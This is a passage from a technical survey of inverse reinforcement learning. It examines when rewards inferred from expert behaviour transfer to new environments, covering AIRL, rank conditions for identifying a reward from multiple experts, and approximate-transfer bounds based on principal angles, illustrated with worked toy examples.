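For example, suppose an expert moves between three rooms in a row. In every room, a safe door leads to the middle room, and a risky door leads to the left or right room with equal probability. The true reward is 1 in the middle room and 0 in the others. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the expert takes the safe door with probability 0.711. A reward of −3 in the left room, 1 in the middle and 3 in the right produces the same behaviour, because the risky door still leads to an average reward of 0. Both rewards depend only on states,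 and all three rooms are linked. If the risky door later always leads to the right room, the expert still takes the safe door with probability 0.711, but the incorrect reward gives a probability of 0.142.

This example contradicts the first theorem of Fu and colleagues as stated. Their proof requires all the states that can follow a given state to have the same shaping potential, but the equations only require the average potential to be the same for each action. The two requirements are equivalent when the same action in the same state always has the same result. Fu and colleagues do assume this in their separate proof that AIRL recovers the true reward, and the gap probably matters little in simulators where it holds.

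The equations can also show that the state-only assumption is false. In the three-room world, they have a solution only if the expert takes the safe door equally often in every room. An entropy-regularised expert who takes it more often in the left room than in the right must have a reward that depends on actions. The two-lever world has only one equation, which always has a solution, so the expert's behaviour there cannot test the assumption.

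### The disputes of 2024

Several research groups found that AIRL transferred poorly in their own tests. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) defend the method and attribute the poor transfer to the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside it. Many groups had used soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns efficiently by reusing old data and maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. The paper proves that a reward learned with SAC contains a leftover term that depends on the expert's policy, and so on the source environment.

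Their proof assumes that the expert maximises reward alone while the learner also receives the bonus. In the proof by Fu and colleagues, both receive the bonus and the extra terms cancel. The leftover terms therefore come from a wrong model of the expert, the problem described in the previous section, and not from a general flaw in SAC.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced decomposability with a condition on a matrix P, which contains the expert's probabilities of moving between states, averaged over its actions. They claim that, for discount factors close to 1, AIRL recovers a state-only reward if the rank of P − I, where I is the identity matrix, is one less than the number of states. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) call this condition necessary and sufficient in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and argue that it almost always holds in large environments.

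Their argument uses random matrix theory, the study of large matrices with random entries. Since the observer usually does not know P, the argument assumes that each of its rows is drawn from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every way of dividing the probability among the next states equally likely. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors. Zhang and colleagues prove that as the number of states grows without limit, P − I has, with high probability, one singular value equal to zero and the rest close to 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states gave similar results. A few obstacles made little difference, but wide barriers moved the singular values further from 1.

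But even if this theorem is correct, it concerns the wrong matrix, because information about a state-only reward comes from comparing actions in the same state, and P averages over those actions. The three-room world has the rank that Zhang and colleagues require, yet two quite different rewards fit the expert's behaviour.

The condition isn't necessary either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the agent never leaves the first or the third and moves from the second to each of the three with probability one third. The rank of P − I is too low to meet the condition, and they conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward. However, if the second state offers three actions that each lead to a different state with certainty, comparing the actions determines the value of all three states, and the reward is known up to a constant. This rank measures whether the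 expert always ends up in the same group of states.

The flat Dirichlet assumption is also unrealistic for these environments, because it implies that any state can follow any other, whereas a point in a maze moves only to nearby positions. If the outcomes of each action really were drawn this way, the reward would be harder to identify in large environments, because any two actions would lead to almost the same mixture of states. With 900 states, state values with a standard deviation of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the expert would typically choose between two actions at odds of about 51 to 49, and the observer would need a very large amount of data to detect the preference.

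The experiments in the later paper do not depend on the rank argument. Zhang and colleagues learned the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses only fresh data from the current policy, and then trained the target policy with SAC. They tested this on three changes of maze and two changes to the ant, one of which doubled the length of its legs. Across five random seeds, the combination performed nearly as well as SAC trained on the true reward in all five transfers, while rewards learned with SAC did poorly. This time Zhang and colleagues attributed the difference to the extra variance from learning on old data.

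AIRL did worse in a more recent comparison. Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped*, a page on a benchmark-results website, lists normalised scores from May 2026 for transfer to a mirrored maze. AIRL scored 6, while two other methods, NEAR and TRIRL, scored 29 and 96. The page doesn't list which form of reward or which learning algorithm the AIRL runs used, and earlier results show that both matter a great deal. The low score is therefore weak evidence about AIRL itself, but it suggests that near-perfect transfer in a maze is not easy to reproduce.

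### When the true reward depends on actions

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that state-only rewards exclude most practical tasks. Rewards for walking and running, for example, penalize large actions to discourage wasted effort.

Fu and colleagues also compared the two versions of AIRL on ordinary imitation tasks, where nothing changes between training and use, and found that the state-only restriction can still lower performance. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the state-action version scored 1,839.8 and the state-only version 891.9, against 1,811.2 for the expert. On the undamaged ant, the state-action version scored 1,238.6 and the state-only version 1,089.3, and on a simulated swimmer the scores were almost equal. Penalties for effort are one possible reason for these gaps, and perhaps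 for part of the shortfall on the damaged ant, but Fu and colleagues did not test this.

An observer who leaves out effort can infer the reverse of a person's true preference and so make wrong predictions in a new environment. Suppose a person in the two-lever world values room A at 1 and room B at 0, but finds lever L so heavy that pulling it reduces the reward by 1.2. With the original wiring, L is worth 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 and R is worth 0, so the person pulls R with probability 0.574. An observer who assumes a state-only reward concludes that the person prefers room B. If the wires are swapped, the light lever leads to the better room, and the person pulls L with probability only 0.109, while the observer expects 0.574.

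A state-only reward also ignores how an agent does something, unless the state records it. A designer could add the last action or the force applied to the state, but the original problem would then return in another form. Arriving in room B using lever L would count as a separate state, which the expert never visits until the wires are swapped, so the demonstrations provide no information about its reward.

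Qureshi and colleagues instead let the reward depend on both state and action, and tied the shaping term to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence what happens next. They tested the learned rewards on a maze with its passage moved to the other side and on a crippled ant, and reported significantly better performance than earlier methods. But under Cao and colleagues' formula, every choice of state values gives a different state-action reward that fits the expert equally well. Empowerment selects one of these rewards, which is the true one only if the expert's own state values follow empowerment. The experiments show that this choice can be useful on these tasks, where being able to move freely usually helps.

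### Different bodies and new combinations

When a robot learns from a person, their bodies have different actions, so the reward has to depend on something they share. Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) summarise earlier attempts in *ConTraIRL*. XIRL (Zakka et al., 2022) learns a visual representation of task progress that is the same for different bodies, and rewards closeness to the goal in that representation. GraphIRL (2023) represents a scene as a graph of interacting objects, so that irrelevant visual differences matter less. TraIRL (2025) learns one abstract description of states from several source tasks and defines the reward on it.

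Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Ant Leg 1,3 disabled (Target)* lists results from January 2025 for an ant with two disabled legs. TraIRL scored 2,917.92, about 87% of the expert's 3,369.05, while AIRL-ME, an AIRL variant, scored 2,098.11, or 62%. These percentages are not comparable with the 41% that Fu and colleagues obtained, because the damage, scoring and demonstrations may differ.

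ConTraIRL addresses a more specific problem, in which each environment combines a dynamics setting, such as floor friction, with a goal, such as a target speed. An observer might have demonstrations of slow running on ice and fast running on a dry floor, and need a reward for fast running on ice. The method requires that the target environment's dynamics setting and goal have each appeared in the source environments, though never together.

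It trains two neural networks, called encoders, that turn a state into a list of numbers. The dynamics encoder learns to give similar outputs for expert states with the same dynamics but different goals, and the goal encoder does the same for expert states with the same goal but different dynamics. Both compare only states from the same phase of the task, such as standing, walking or running. Another training objective separates the expert's states from the learner's. The reward for a state is the sum of two similarity scores, one for each encoding, measured against the average expert encoding for the same dynamics, goal and phase. The learner also receives a few expert states from the target environment, called anchors, to calibrate the reward where the target states look unfamiliar.

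Gui and colleagues tested the method in simulation on four standard control tasks and on assistive robotics tasks. They report that it achieved the highest normalised return of the compared methods on all four control tasks, and higher returns and success rates on the robotics tasks. Their theoretical argument for transfer assumes that the encoders separate dynamics from goals exactly.

ConTraIRL needs far more information than AIRL, including demonstrations from several environments and labels for the dynamics, the goal and the current phase. It also has a more limited aim. AIRL aims to recover what the expert wants, which would then apply under any transition law. ConTraIRL rewards behavior that resembles what experts did under the same dynamics and for the same goal, so it has no basis for assigning rewards on a kind of floor that no expert has run on.

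## Two experts in two environments: the rank condition

Restricting a reward to states makes it transferable only if the expert is indifferent between actions. Without that assumption, an observer can let the reward depend on both states and actions, and watch an expert with the same reward in a second environment. Cao and colleagues worked out when two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned their condition into one that a computer can check. Both papers assume entropy-regularised experts. The two experts can be different agents with the same reward, or one agent that has adapted to a change in its surroundings.

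### What one policy leaves free

The previous section used Cao and colleagues' formula for every reward that fits a policy π:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

It comes from the expert's choice rule, λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), by writing out Q and solving for the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any v an observer chooses, the expert's state values under the resulting reward equal v.

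With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

In the two-lever world, setting v to 1.241 at the start, 1 in room A and 0 elsewhere gives the room reward. Changing v in room A to 0 gives the lever reward. Cao and colleagues point out that one common model of behaviour in effect makes v the same everywhere, which amounts to assuming that the expert ignores the future.

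*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits both the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues with the finding that these numbers stay free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the finding to continuous states and actions.

### What a second environment adds

Suppose that an expert with the same reward acts in another environment, which has the same states and actions but its own transition law T₂ and discount factor γ₂. The formula now gives the reward twice, once from each policy. The two expressions must agree for every state and action, so

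[v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) v₁(s′)] − [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) v₂(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s)

The observer knows everything here except the state values v₁ and v₂. There are 2n unknowns and nk equations. If the equations determine v₁ up to a constant, the formula gives the reward up to a constant.

Any two solutions of such a system differ by a solution of the same equations with zero on the right-hand side. Cao and colleagues therefore ask which functions w₁ and w₂ satisfy

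w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) w₂(s′)

for every state and action. Each side is the change that potential shaping makes to a reward on states and actions, so a solution is a shaping that neither expert's behaviour reveals. Constant functions always solve the equations. If w₁ is c everywhere, the left side is (1 − γ₁)c, and setting w₂ to (1 − γ₁)c/(1 − γ₂) everywhere matches it. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if every solution has at least one of the two functions constant, in which case the other is constant too. They prove that two experts in such a pair identify the reward up to a constant.

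This definition is hard to check directly, because it concerns all possible functions. Rolland and colleagues write the left-hand side of the equations as a matrix with a row for each state and action and 2n columns. In the row for state s and action a, the first n columns contain 1 for state s itself, minus γ₁ times the probability of each next state. The other n columns contain the same quantities for the second environment with the opposite sign. Since constant functions always solve the equations, the rank of this matrix can be at most 2n − 1. Rolland and colleagues prove that the experts identify the reward up to a constant exactly when

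rank = 2n − 1

This is equivalent to Cao and colleagues' condition, and standard software can check it. With three experts, the matrix has n more columns and the required rank is 3n − 1.

Extra equations also allow a test of the assumptions. With 18 states and 5 actions, for example, there are 90 equations for 36 unknowns, and they will usually have no solution if the two experts do not share a reward.

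### The two levers again

The two-lever world has four states: the start, rooms A and B, and the end. With the original and the swapped wiring as the two environments, the required rank is 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. But the agent has a choice only at the start, so the start contributes two distinct rows, one per lever, and each of the other states contributes one. These five rows have rank 5, so the condition fails.

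The second environment still lets an observer separate the room reward from the lever reward. Let a be the reward for pulling L minus the reward for pulling R, and let b be the reward of room A minus that of room B. The log odds of pulling L over R are a + 0.9b with the original wiring and a − 0.9b with the swapped wiring, so an observer who knows both values can solve for a and b. For the person with the heavy lever in the previous section, the log odds are −0.3 before the swap and −2.1 after it, which gives a = −1.2 and b = 1. These values are correct, and they mean that the person dislikes the lever and prefers room A. The state-only observer had concluded that the same person preferred room B.

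The observer still doesn't know how good the rooms are compared with the end state, because rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B produce the same behaviour under both wirings as −4 for A and −5 for B. If L is then rewired to lead straight to the end, while R leads to A, an expert with the true rewards of 1 and 0 pulls R with probability 0.711. An observer who had inferred −4 and −5 would predict 0.027.

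### Variables the agent cannot influence

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward, even up to a constant, if the environments contain a variable whose changes over time depend only on its own previous value, and not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. Economists call such a variable exogenous. Examples include the weather, customer demand and stock market movements. The variable may affect everything else, and it may behave differently in each environment.

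The proof adds a fixed bonus to the reward whenever the variable has a particular value. Suppose a delivery driver enjoys sunny days. The driver can't control the weather, so the bonus adds the same expected amount to every course of action and never affects a choice. The same is true in a rainier city. The bonus affects choices only in an environment where the agent gains some influence over the variable, for instance if the driver can choose which city to work in.

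In the two-lever world, the hidden variable of this kind is the stage the agent has reached: start, room or end. Whichever lever the agent pulls, and under either wiring, it goes from the start to a room and then to the end, so its stage depends only on the previous stage. The rank of 5 leaves three of the eight unknowns free, one for each stage. Rewiring L to lead straight to the end lets the agent control the stage, which is why the observer's prediction can then fail so badly.

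### Changing only the discount factor

The two experts can also share the same transition law and differ only in their discount factors. Rolland and colleagues show that the condition then reduces to the previous section's condition for identifying a state-only reward from a single expert, which requires the matrix of differences between the actions' transition probabilities to have rank n − 1.

The argument is short. Under a single transition law, an undetected shaping must satisfy

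w₁(s) − w₂(s) = Σ T(s′|s, a) [γ₁w₁(s′) − γ₂w₂(s′)]

for every action. The left side does not depend on the action, so the expected value of γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ at the next state must be the same for all actions. If the actions differ enough, only a constant function has this property. The equation then makes w₁ − w₂ the same constant, and since the discount factors differ, w₁ and w₂ must both be constant.

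An environment varied enough to identify a state-only reward from one expert can therefore identify any reward on states and actions from two experts with different discount factors. The three-room world of the previous section is not varied enough. There, the two rewards that fit the expert at a discount factor of 0.9 fit equally well at every other discount factor.

Cao and colleagues also study a standard control model in which the agent's actions shift the state linearly, with random noise, and the reward is a quadratic function of state and action. They conclude that two discount factors are always enough in that model.

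They tested the idea on a randomly generated environment with 10 states and 5 actions, searching for a reward by numerical optimisation from six random starting points. With one expert at a discount factor of 0.95, the rewards they found reproduced the expert's policy almost exactly but did not match the true reward. When they added a second expert with a discount factor of 0.25, they consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

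### Enough for a third environment

An observer often wants to predict behaviour in one particular target environment and doesn't need the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues say that two environments generalise to a third if every reward that fits both experts leads to an optimal policy in the third. They give an exact condition for this. Build the matrix for all three environments, as if the observer had also watched an expert in the target. The two source environments generalise to the target exactly when

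rank for two environments = rank for three environments − n

Including the target as a third environment adds n unknowns. If the rank rises by exactly n, the new equations only determine the new unknowns, so an expert in the target would reveal nothing more about the reward. The remaining uncertainty about the reward then doesn't affect which policy is optimal in the target. If the rank rises by more than n, some reward fits both experts but leads to a suboptimal policy in the target.

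In the two-lever world, the rank for two environments is 5. If each lever in the target leads to one of the rooms, with any probabilities and any discount factor, the rank for three environments is 9. Since 9 − 4 = 5, the condition holds, and the observer can predict the expert's behaviour without knowing the whole reward. If instead L leads to the end and R to room A in the target, the rank for three environments is 10, and the condition fails.

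Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that transfer to new transition laws in general requires knowing the reward up to a constant. This is consistent with the weaker condition, which applies only to a target environment that the observer can describe in advance. An observer who does not know where the learned reward will be used needs the stronger condition.

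Rolland and colleagues also ask when two discount factors generalise to every other discount factor under the same transition law. It is sufficient that one action commutes with all the others, meaning that whether the agent takes it before or after another action does not affect where the agent is likely to end up. On a grid without edges, for example, going right and then up leads to the same place as going up and then right.

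Without this condition, the result can fail. Rolland and colleagues construct an example with three states and two actions in which the rank is 4 for two discount factors and 8 for three. The condition would require 8 − 3 to equal 4, but 8 − 3 is 5. A rank of 8 is the maximum for three experts, so in this example a third discount factor would identify the reward up to a constant.

### Tests in simulated environments

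Rolland and colleagues computed the rank for several simulated environments and compared the recovered rewards with the true ones. The table adds the two-lever world for comparison.

| Environment | States | Difference between the two source environments | Rank needed | Rank found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levers | 4 | Wiring | 7 | 5 |
| Random environments | 18 | Random transition laws | 35 | 35 in all 100 trials |
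| Gridworld | 100 | Noise in movement | 199 | 199 |
| Firm investment | 400 | Volatility of productivity | 799 | 552 |
| Firm investment, three known features | 400 | Volatility of productivity | 803 | 803 |

In the gridworld, an agent moved up, down, left or right, but landed on a random neighbouring square with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. The discount factor was 0.9 in both. The true reward depended on both the square and the move, with a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for down, 10 for left and none for up. A state-only method could not have represented these penalties. The two experts were enough to identify the reward up to a constant, and so were two experts with the same noise and different discount factors.

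An agent that tries to leave this grid stays where it is. Without this rule, every step would take the agent to a square of the other colour, as if the grid were a chessboard. The agent could not influence the colour of its square, so the rank would be too low.

The windy gridworld adds a wind that pushes the agent one extra step in a random direction. The state includes the wind direction, which makes 400 states. The reward is not identifiable because the agent cannot control the wind. But as Rolland and colleagues added experts who faced different wind distributions, the uncertainty about the reward shrank until there were four experts, then stopped shrinking. With four or more experts, the learned reward also gave the optimal policy under new wind distributions. The researchers conjecture that the number of experts required is linked to the number of wind directions.

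This is probably because an expert deciding whether to move to a square considers the average value of being there over all the winds it might meet. Each new wind distribution reveals a different average. With four directions, four sufficiently different distributions are enough, because any other distribution is a weighted combination of them. But the guarantee covers only changes in the wind. If the floor became more slippery, the observer could make wrong predictions, because all the experts walked on the same floor and their behaviour cannot reveal a shaping that depends only on the agent's position.

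The investment model comes from corporate finance. In each period, a firm chooses how much to invest, given its capital and its randomly fluctuating productivity. Rolland and colleagues divided capital and productivity into 20 levels each. The two source environments differed only in the volatility of productivity, which was 0.02 in one and 0.04 in the other. The rank of 552 leaves 248 of the 800 unknowns free, whereas an identifiable reward would leave only one. Twenty of the 248 come from the 20 levels of productivity, which the firm cannot control. The other 228 remain because the two environments are so similar. Even so, the generalisation condition held for a third environment with a volatility of 0.6, and the recovered reward gave the same policy there as the true one.

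In all these tests, the learner had exact policies and transition laws. The results confirm the algebra but do not show how well the method works with limited data, which the next section covers.

### Using knowledge about the reward

Prior knowledge can replace some of the missing evidence. When the observer knows that the reward is a weighted sum of d given features, but not the weights, Rolland and colleagues add d columns to the matrix. If some weighted sum of the features is the same for every state and action, the observer needs a rank of 2n + d − 1, which identifies the reward up to a constant. Otherwise, a rank of 2n + d identifies the reward exactly.

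The features in the investment model are the firm's output, its capital after depreciation and the amount it invests, with true weights of 1, 1 and −1. The rank was 803 (2 × 400 + 3), so the reward was exactly identifiable, even though the firm cannot control its productivity. The observer can rule out the previously undetectable bonuses, such as a fixed amount for each level of productivity, because they are not weighted sums of these three features. But the list of features has to be complete. If managers also cared about workforce size, the observer would have to explain their choices using only output, capital and investment.

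*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports another condition, under which a single expert is enough to identify the reward exactly. The observer must know a policy whose expected immediate reward is zero in every state, such as always choosing an option whose reward is known to be zero. Averaging Cao and colleagues' formula over that policy makes the left side zero. This leaves n equations in the n unknown state values, and this system always has exactly one solution.

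The condition is powerful because it assumes a lot. In the two-lever world, there is nothing to decide in either room, so every policy has the same expected reward there, and the condition would force the reward of both rooms to be zero. For a person who likes room A and is indifferent between the levers, the method would then return exactly the lever reward, which is wrong.

### One expert with a deadline

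A single expert in a single environment can also be enough if the task ends after a fixed number of steps. The expert behaves differently as the deadline approaches because it has fewer steps left to plan for. If the reward itself stays the same, the formula must give the same reward at every step, so each step constrains the reward as another environment would. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which one expert identifies the reward up to a constant.

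*Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with a 15-step deadline. Each action succeeded with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moved to a random neighbouring square or stayed where it was. One expert identified the reward up to a constant from any starting square. When the agent could no longer stay in the same square, one expert was not enough. The chessboard explains this too, since the agent can no longer influence when it stands on a black square.

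The method requires a reward that does not change with time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for a reward that may differ at each step. In that case, the observer can choose the state values freely at every step before the last, so the reward is ambiguous again.

### What the observer has to know

All of these results assume that the observer knows how random the experts' choices are. If both experts have the same unknown temperature, assuming the wrong one only rescales the reward, which is harmless. If their temperatures differ, the observer can infer the wrong reward. Suppose both experts in the two-lever world have the room reward, but the expert with the swapped wiring has a temperature of 2 instead of 1. That expert pulls L with probability 0.389 instead of 0.289. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 for both concludes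 that room A is worth only 0.75 more than room B and that pulling L is worth 0.225 more than pulling R.

Both the observer and the expert must also know the transition law. Suppose a person likes room A but has not noticed that someone has swapped the wires. This person pulls L with probability 0.711 in both environments, as somebody with the lever reward would. An observer who assumes that the person knows about the swap infers that the person likes the left lever. Comparing an expert's behavior before and after a change is therefore informative only once the expert has adapted to the change.

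The equations also require the experts' probability of taking each action in every state of both environments. Rolland and colleagues say that their results still hold if a different strongly convex function replaces the entropy bonus, but not for experts who always take the best action or who make mistakes at a fixed rate, however serious the mistakes are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show, however, that identification up to shaping follows from the entropy bonus in particular and can fail under other bonuses, such as one that leads experts never to take some actions. It can also fail when safety constraints limit what the expert may do.

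Finally, the reward for each state and action must be the same number in both environments. This can fail if the reward depends on outcomes that the state does not describe, because its average can differ between environments. Suppose that pulling lever L sometimes sounds a chime, which the person values at 1, and that the person cares about nothing else. The chime sounds with probability 0.8 in the original environment, but by the time someone swaps the wires, the mechanism has worn and the probability is 0.2. The state does not record the chime, so the average reward for pulling L has dropped from 0.8 to 0.2 without the observer knowing.

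The person pulls L with probability 0.690 and then 0.550. Solving the two equations for the levers gives a reward of 0.5 for pulling L and a preference of 0.33 for room A, although this person doesn't care about the room. The observer can't detect the error in such a small environment, because there are only two informative equations for two unknowns. In a larger environment with more actions, the equations might have no solution, which would reveal the problem. An observer who suspected the cause could add the chime to the state, and the equations would then treat it as one more state with its own reward.

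## Finite demonstrations and nearly identical environments

The rank condition determines only whether a pair of environments identifies the reward up to a constant, and it assumes that the observer knows exactly how often each expert takes each action. With a finite number of demonstrations, an observer can only look for a reward under which both experts seem nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case in which the exact opposite of the true reward passes this test, even though the two environments satisfy the rank condition.

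They therefore study approximate transfer. A learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if, under every law in the set, its optimal policy is at most ε-suboptimal for the true reward. Their experts are entropy-regularised, their rewards depend on states and actions, and suboptimality includes the entropy bonus.

### An opposite reward that fits both experts

The example has two states and two actions. Call the states low and high, and the actions wait and go. The true reward is 1 in the high state and 0 in the low state, whatever the agent does. The discount factor is 0.9, the temperature is 1, and the agent starts in either state with equal probability. There are three environments:

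- In the no-influence environment, the next state is low with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does.
- In the weak-influence environment, the next state is low with probability 0.25, except that waiting in the low state raises this probability by a small amount β.
- In the target environment, an agent in the low state stays there if it waits and moves to the high state if it goes. It never leaves the high state.

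(The paper's formula for the target has waiting matter in the high state instead. That version gives a loss of about 1.14, while the version described here reproduces the published figure of 4.81, so the formula is probably a misprint.)

In the no-influence environment, the expert cannot affect what happens next, and both actions earn the same reward, so it chooses each half the time. It would do the same if the high state were worth −1 or 50. An observer can conclude that neither action carries a reward of its own, but learns nothing about which state is better.

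In the weak-influence environment, an expert who likes the high state waits slightly less than half the time in the low state. One with the opposite reward, −1 in the high state, waits slightly more than half the time. The size of the gap depends on β:

| β | Probability of waiting in the low state, true reward | Same, opposite reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.498 | 0.502 |
| 0.1 | 0.476 | 0.524 |
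| 0.75 | 0.286 | 0.767 |

The rank condition holds for every β above zero. But at β = 0.01, an observer needs about 200,000 decisions in the low state before the frequency of waiting is typically two standard errors from one half. At β = 0.1, about 1,800 are enough. With fewer decisions, sampling noise can easily favour the wrong sign.

The opposite reward explains the experts' behavior very well. Under this reward, the expert in the no-influence environment is exactly optimal, and at β = 0.01 the expert in the weak-influence environment earns only about 0.0001 less total discounted reward than the best policy.

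In the target environment, an expert with the true reward leaves the low state with probability 0.787 at each step. A policy trained on the opposite reward leaves with probability only 0.041, so it spends a long time in a state where it earns no reward. Averaged over the two starting states, this policy collects about 11.4, compared with 16.2 for the best policy, a loss of 4.81. An agent that ignored the demonstrations and chose at random would lose only 0.18.

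### Two lines at a narrow angle

The changes to the reward that an expert's behaviour cannot reveal are almost the same in the two environments. In the no-influence environment, an observer cannot detect adding any amount c to the reward for both actions in the high state. In the weak-influence environment, the undetectable change adds c in the high state and also 0.9βc for waiting in the low state, which offsets the small effect of waiting on the chance of reaching the high state.

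If we ignore constants, each set of undetectable changes is a line through the true reward. With exact knowledge of both policies, the observer can identify the reward as the point where the two lines cross, provided the lines are different. With finite data, each line becomes a strip, and the reward may lie anywhere in the overlap. The overlap is a small square if the strips cross at a right angle, and a long, thin diamond if they are nearly parallel. If each strip extends δ on either side of its line and the lines meet at an angle θ, the far corners of the diamond are δ / sin(θ/2) from the true reward.

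At β = 0.01, the angle is 0.37 degrees, and the diamond is 313 times as long as the error in each environment. At β = 0.1, the angle is 3.8 degrees and the factor is 30. Even at β = 0.75, the largest value the example allows, the angle is only 36 degrees and the factor is 3.3. The opposite reward is at distance 2 from the true reward, but it lies exactly on the line for the no-influence environment and, at β = 0.01, only 0.013 from the line for the weak-influence environment.

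With more states, the undetectable changes form higher-dimensional sets, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare them by their principal angles. Each environment's set contains every change that potential shaping can make to a reward on states and actions. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one set and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already used, until there is one angle for each state. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of the matrix product of orthonormal bases for the two sets.

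The first principal angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward cannot be detected in any environment. The second is positive exactly when the rank condition holds, so its size measures how far the condition is from failing. In the two-state example, the second angle is the angle between the two lines.

Transition laws that are close to each other always have small angles between them, but laws that look very different can too. If β is zero, the chance of landing in the low state is 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, yet the angle is zero. The agent cannot influence the next state in either environment, so an observer learns the same thing from the expert's behaviour in both. An observer choosing a second environment should therefore look for one that changes the effects of the actions relative to each other.

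### What two different environments guarantee

Suppose two experts share a true reward, and each has a suboptimality of at most ε̂ under the learned reward. Theorem 3.10 of the paper says that the learned reward is then ε-transferable to every transition law, with

ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2))

Here θ₂ is the second principal angle between the two environments. The constants η and σ bound how suboptimal the optimal policy for one reward is under another. If d is the distance between the two rewards, ignoring any part of their difference that is undetectable in the environment, this suboptimality lies between σd²/2 and d²/(2η).

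In the proof, the lower limit and the experts' small suboptimality imply that the learned reward is at most √(2ε̂/σ) from the true one in each source environment. The diamond argument multiplies this distance by up to 1/sin(θ₂/2), and the upper limit converts the result into a bound on suboptimality in the target. When θ₂ is small, doubling it reduces this bound by a factor of about four.

For the usual entropy bonus, also called Shannon entropy, the constant is enormous. If n is the number of states, k the number of actions, H = 1/(1 − γ), and R the largest possible reward, the paper gives

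ε = 2H² D n k^(2+H) exp(2RH/λ) ε̂ / (ν² λ sin²(θ₂/2))

where λ is the temperature, D is the largest distance between two rewards the observer considers possible, and ν is the smallest share of time, discounted, that any policy spends in a state. In the two-state example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the bound on ε is more than 10¹⁸ times ε̂ even if the two environments are at a right angle. No realistic number of demonstrations makes up for that.

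The exponential arises because such an expert may take a bad action with probability as low as exp(−2RH/λ) divided by a power of k, and an observer learns little about the reward of an action that almost never occurs. A more deterministic expert, with a lower temperature, is therefore harder to learn from. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also analyse experts who maximise reward plus a different bonus, the Tsallis entropy. These experts take bad actions more often, so the constant grows only as a power of H, and in the same example it falls to about 10¹². The analysis does not establish whether real experts behave this way.

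The bounds are sufficient conditions for the worst case, and the paper leaves open when the constants can be improved. The example suggests the bounds are very loose. At β = 0.01, the loss in the target is roughly 40,000 times the weak-influence expert's loss under the opposite reward, while the formula allows a factor of about 10²³. A factor of 40,000 is still a serious problem, and it comes from the narrow angle.

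### One environment and a similar target

Theorem 3.11 covers an observer with a single expert and a target whose transition law resembles the source's. If the expert's suboptimality under the learned reward is at most ε̂, the reward is transferable to the target with

ε = (2/η) max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max)}

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between source and target. Every undetectable change in the source has to be nearly undetectable in the target, so the largest angle matters here. With two experts, only the second angle matters, because the observer wants the two sets to have nothing in common except constants.

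Only the first term shrinks with more demonstrations. The second arises because the observer has never seen the expert in any other environment, and it depends on D, the range of rewards the observer allows. If rewards could be of any size, D would be infinite and there would be no guarantee, which agrees with Skalse and Abate's impossibility result for small changes in the transition law.

The value of sin θ_max is at most the distance between the transition laws multiplied by γ/(1 − γ) and by the square root of the ratio of states to actions. For two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 9. A longer planning horizon therefore makes even small differences between a simulator and the real machine matter more.

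### How many demonstrations

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose a simple algorithm for making ε̂ small. It starts from an arbitrary reward and finds a nearly optimal policy for it in each environment. It then raises the reward for a state and action if the expert takes that action there more often than the policy does, and lowers it if the expert does so less often. After repeating these steps many times, it returns the average of all the rewards it has tried.

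The number of demonstrations needed from each of K experts grows in proportion to K/ε̂², so halving ε̂ quadruples it. With the constants in the proof, about 16 million demonstrations are needed from each expert when there are two experts, four state-action pairs, a per-step ε̂ of 0.01 and 95% confidence. This is also a worst-case figure.

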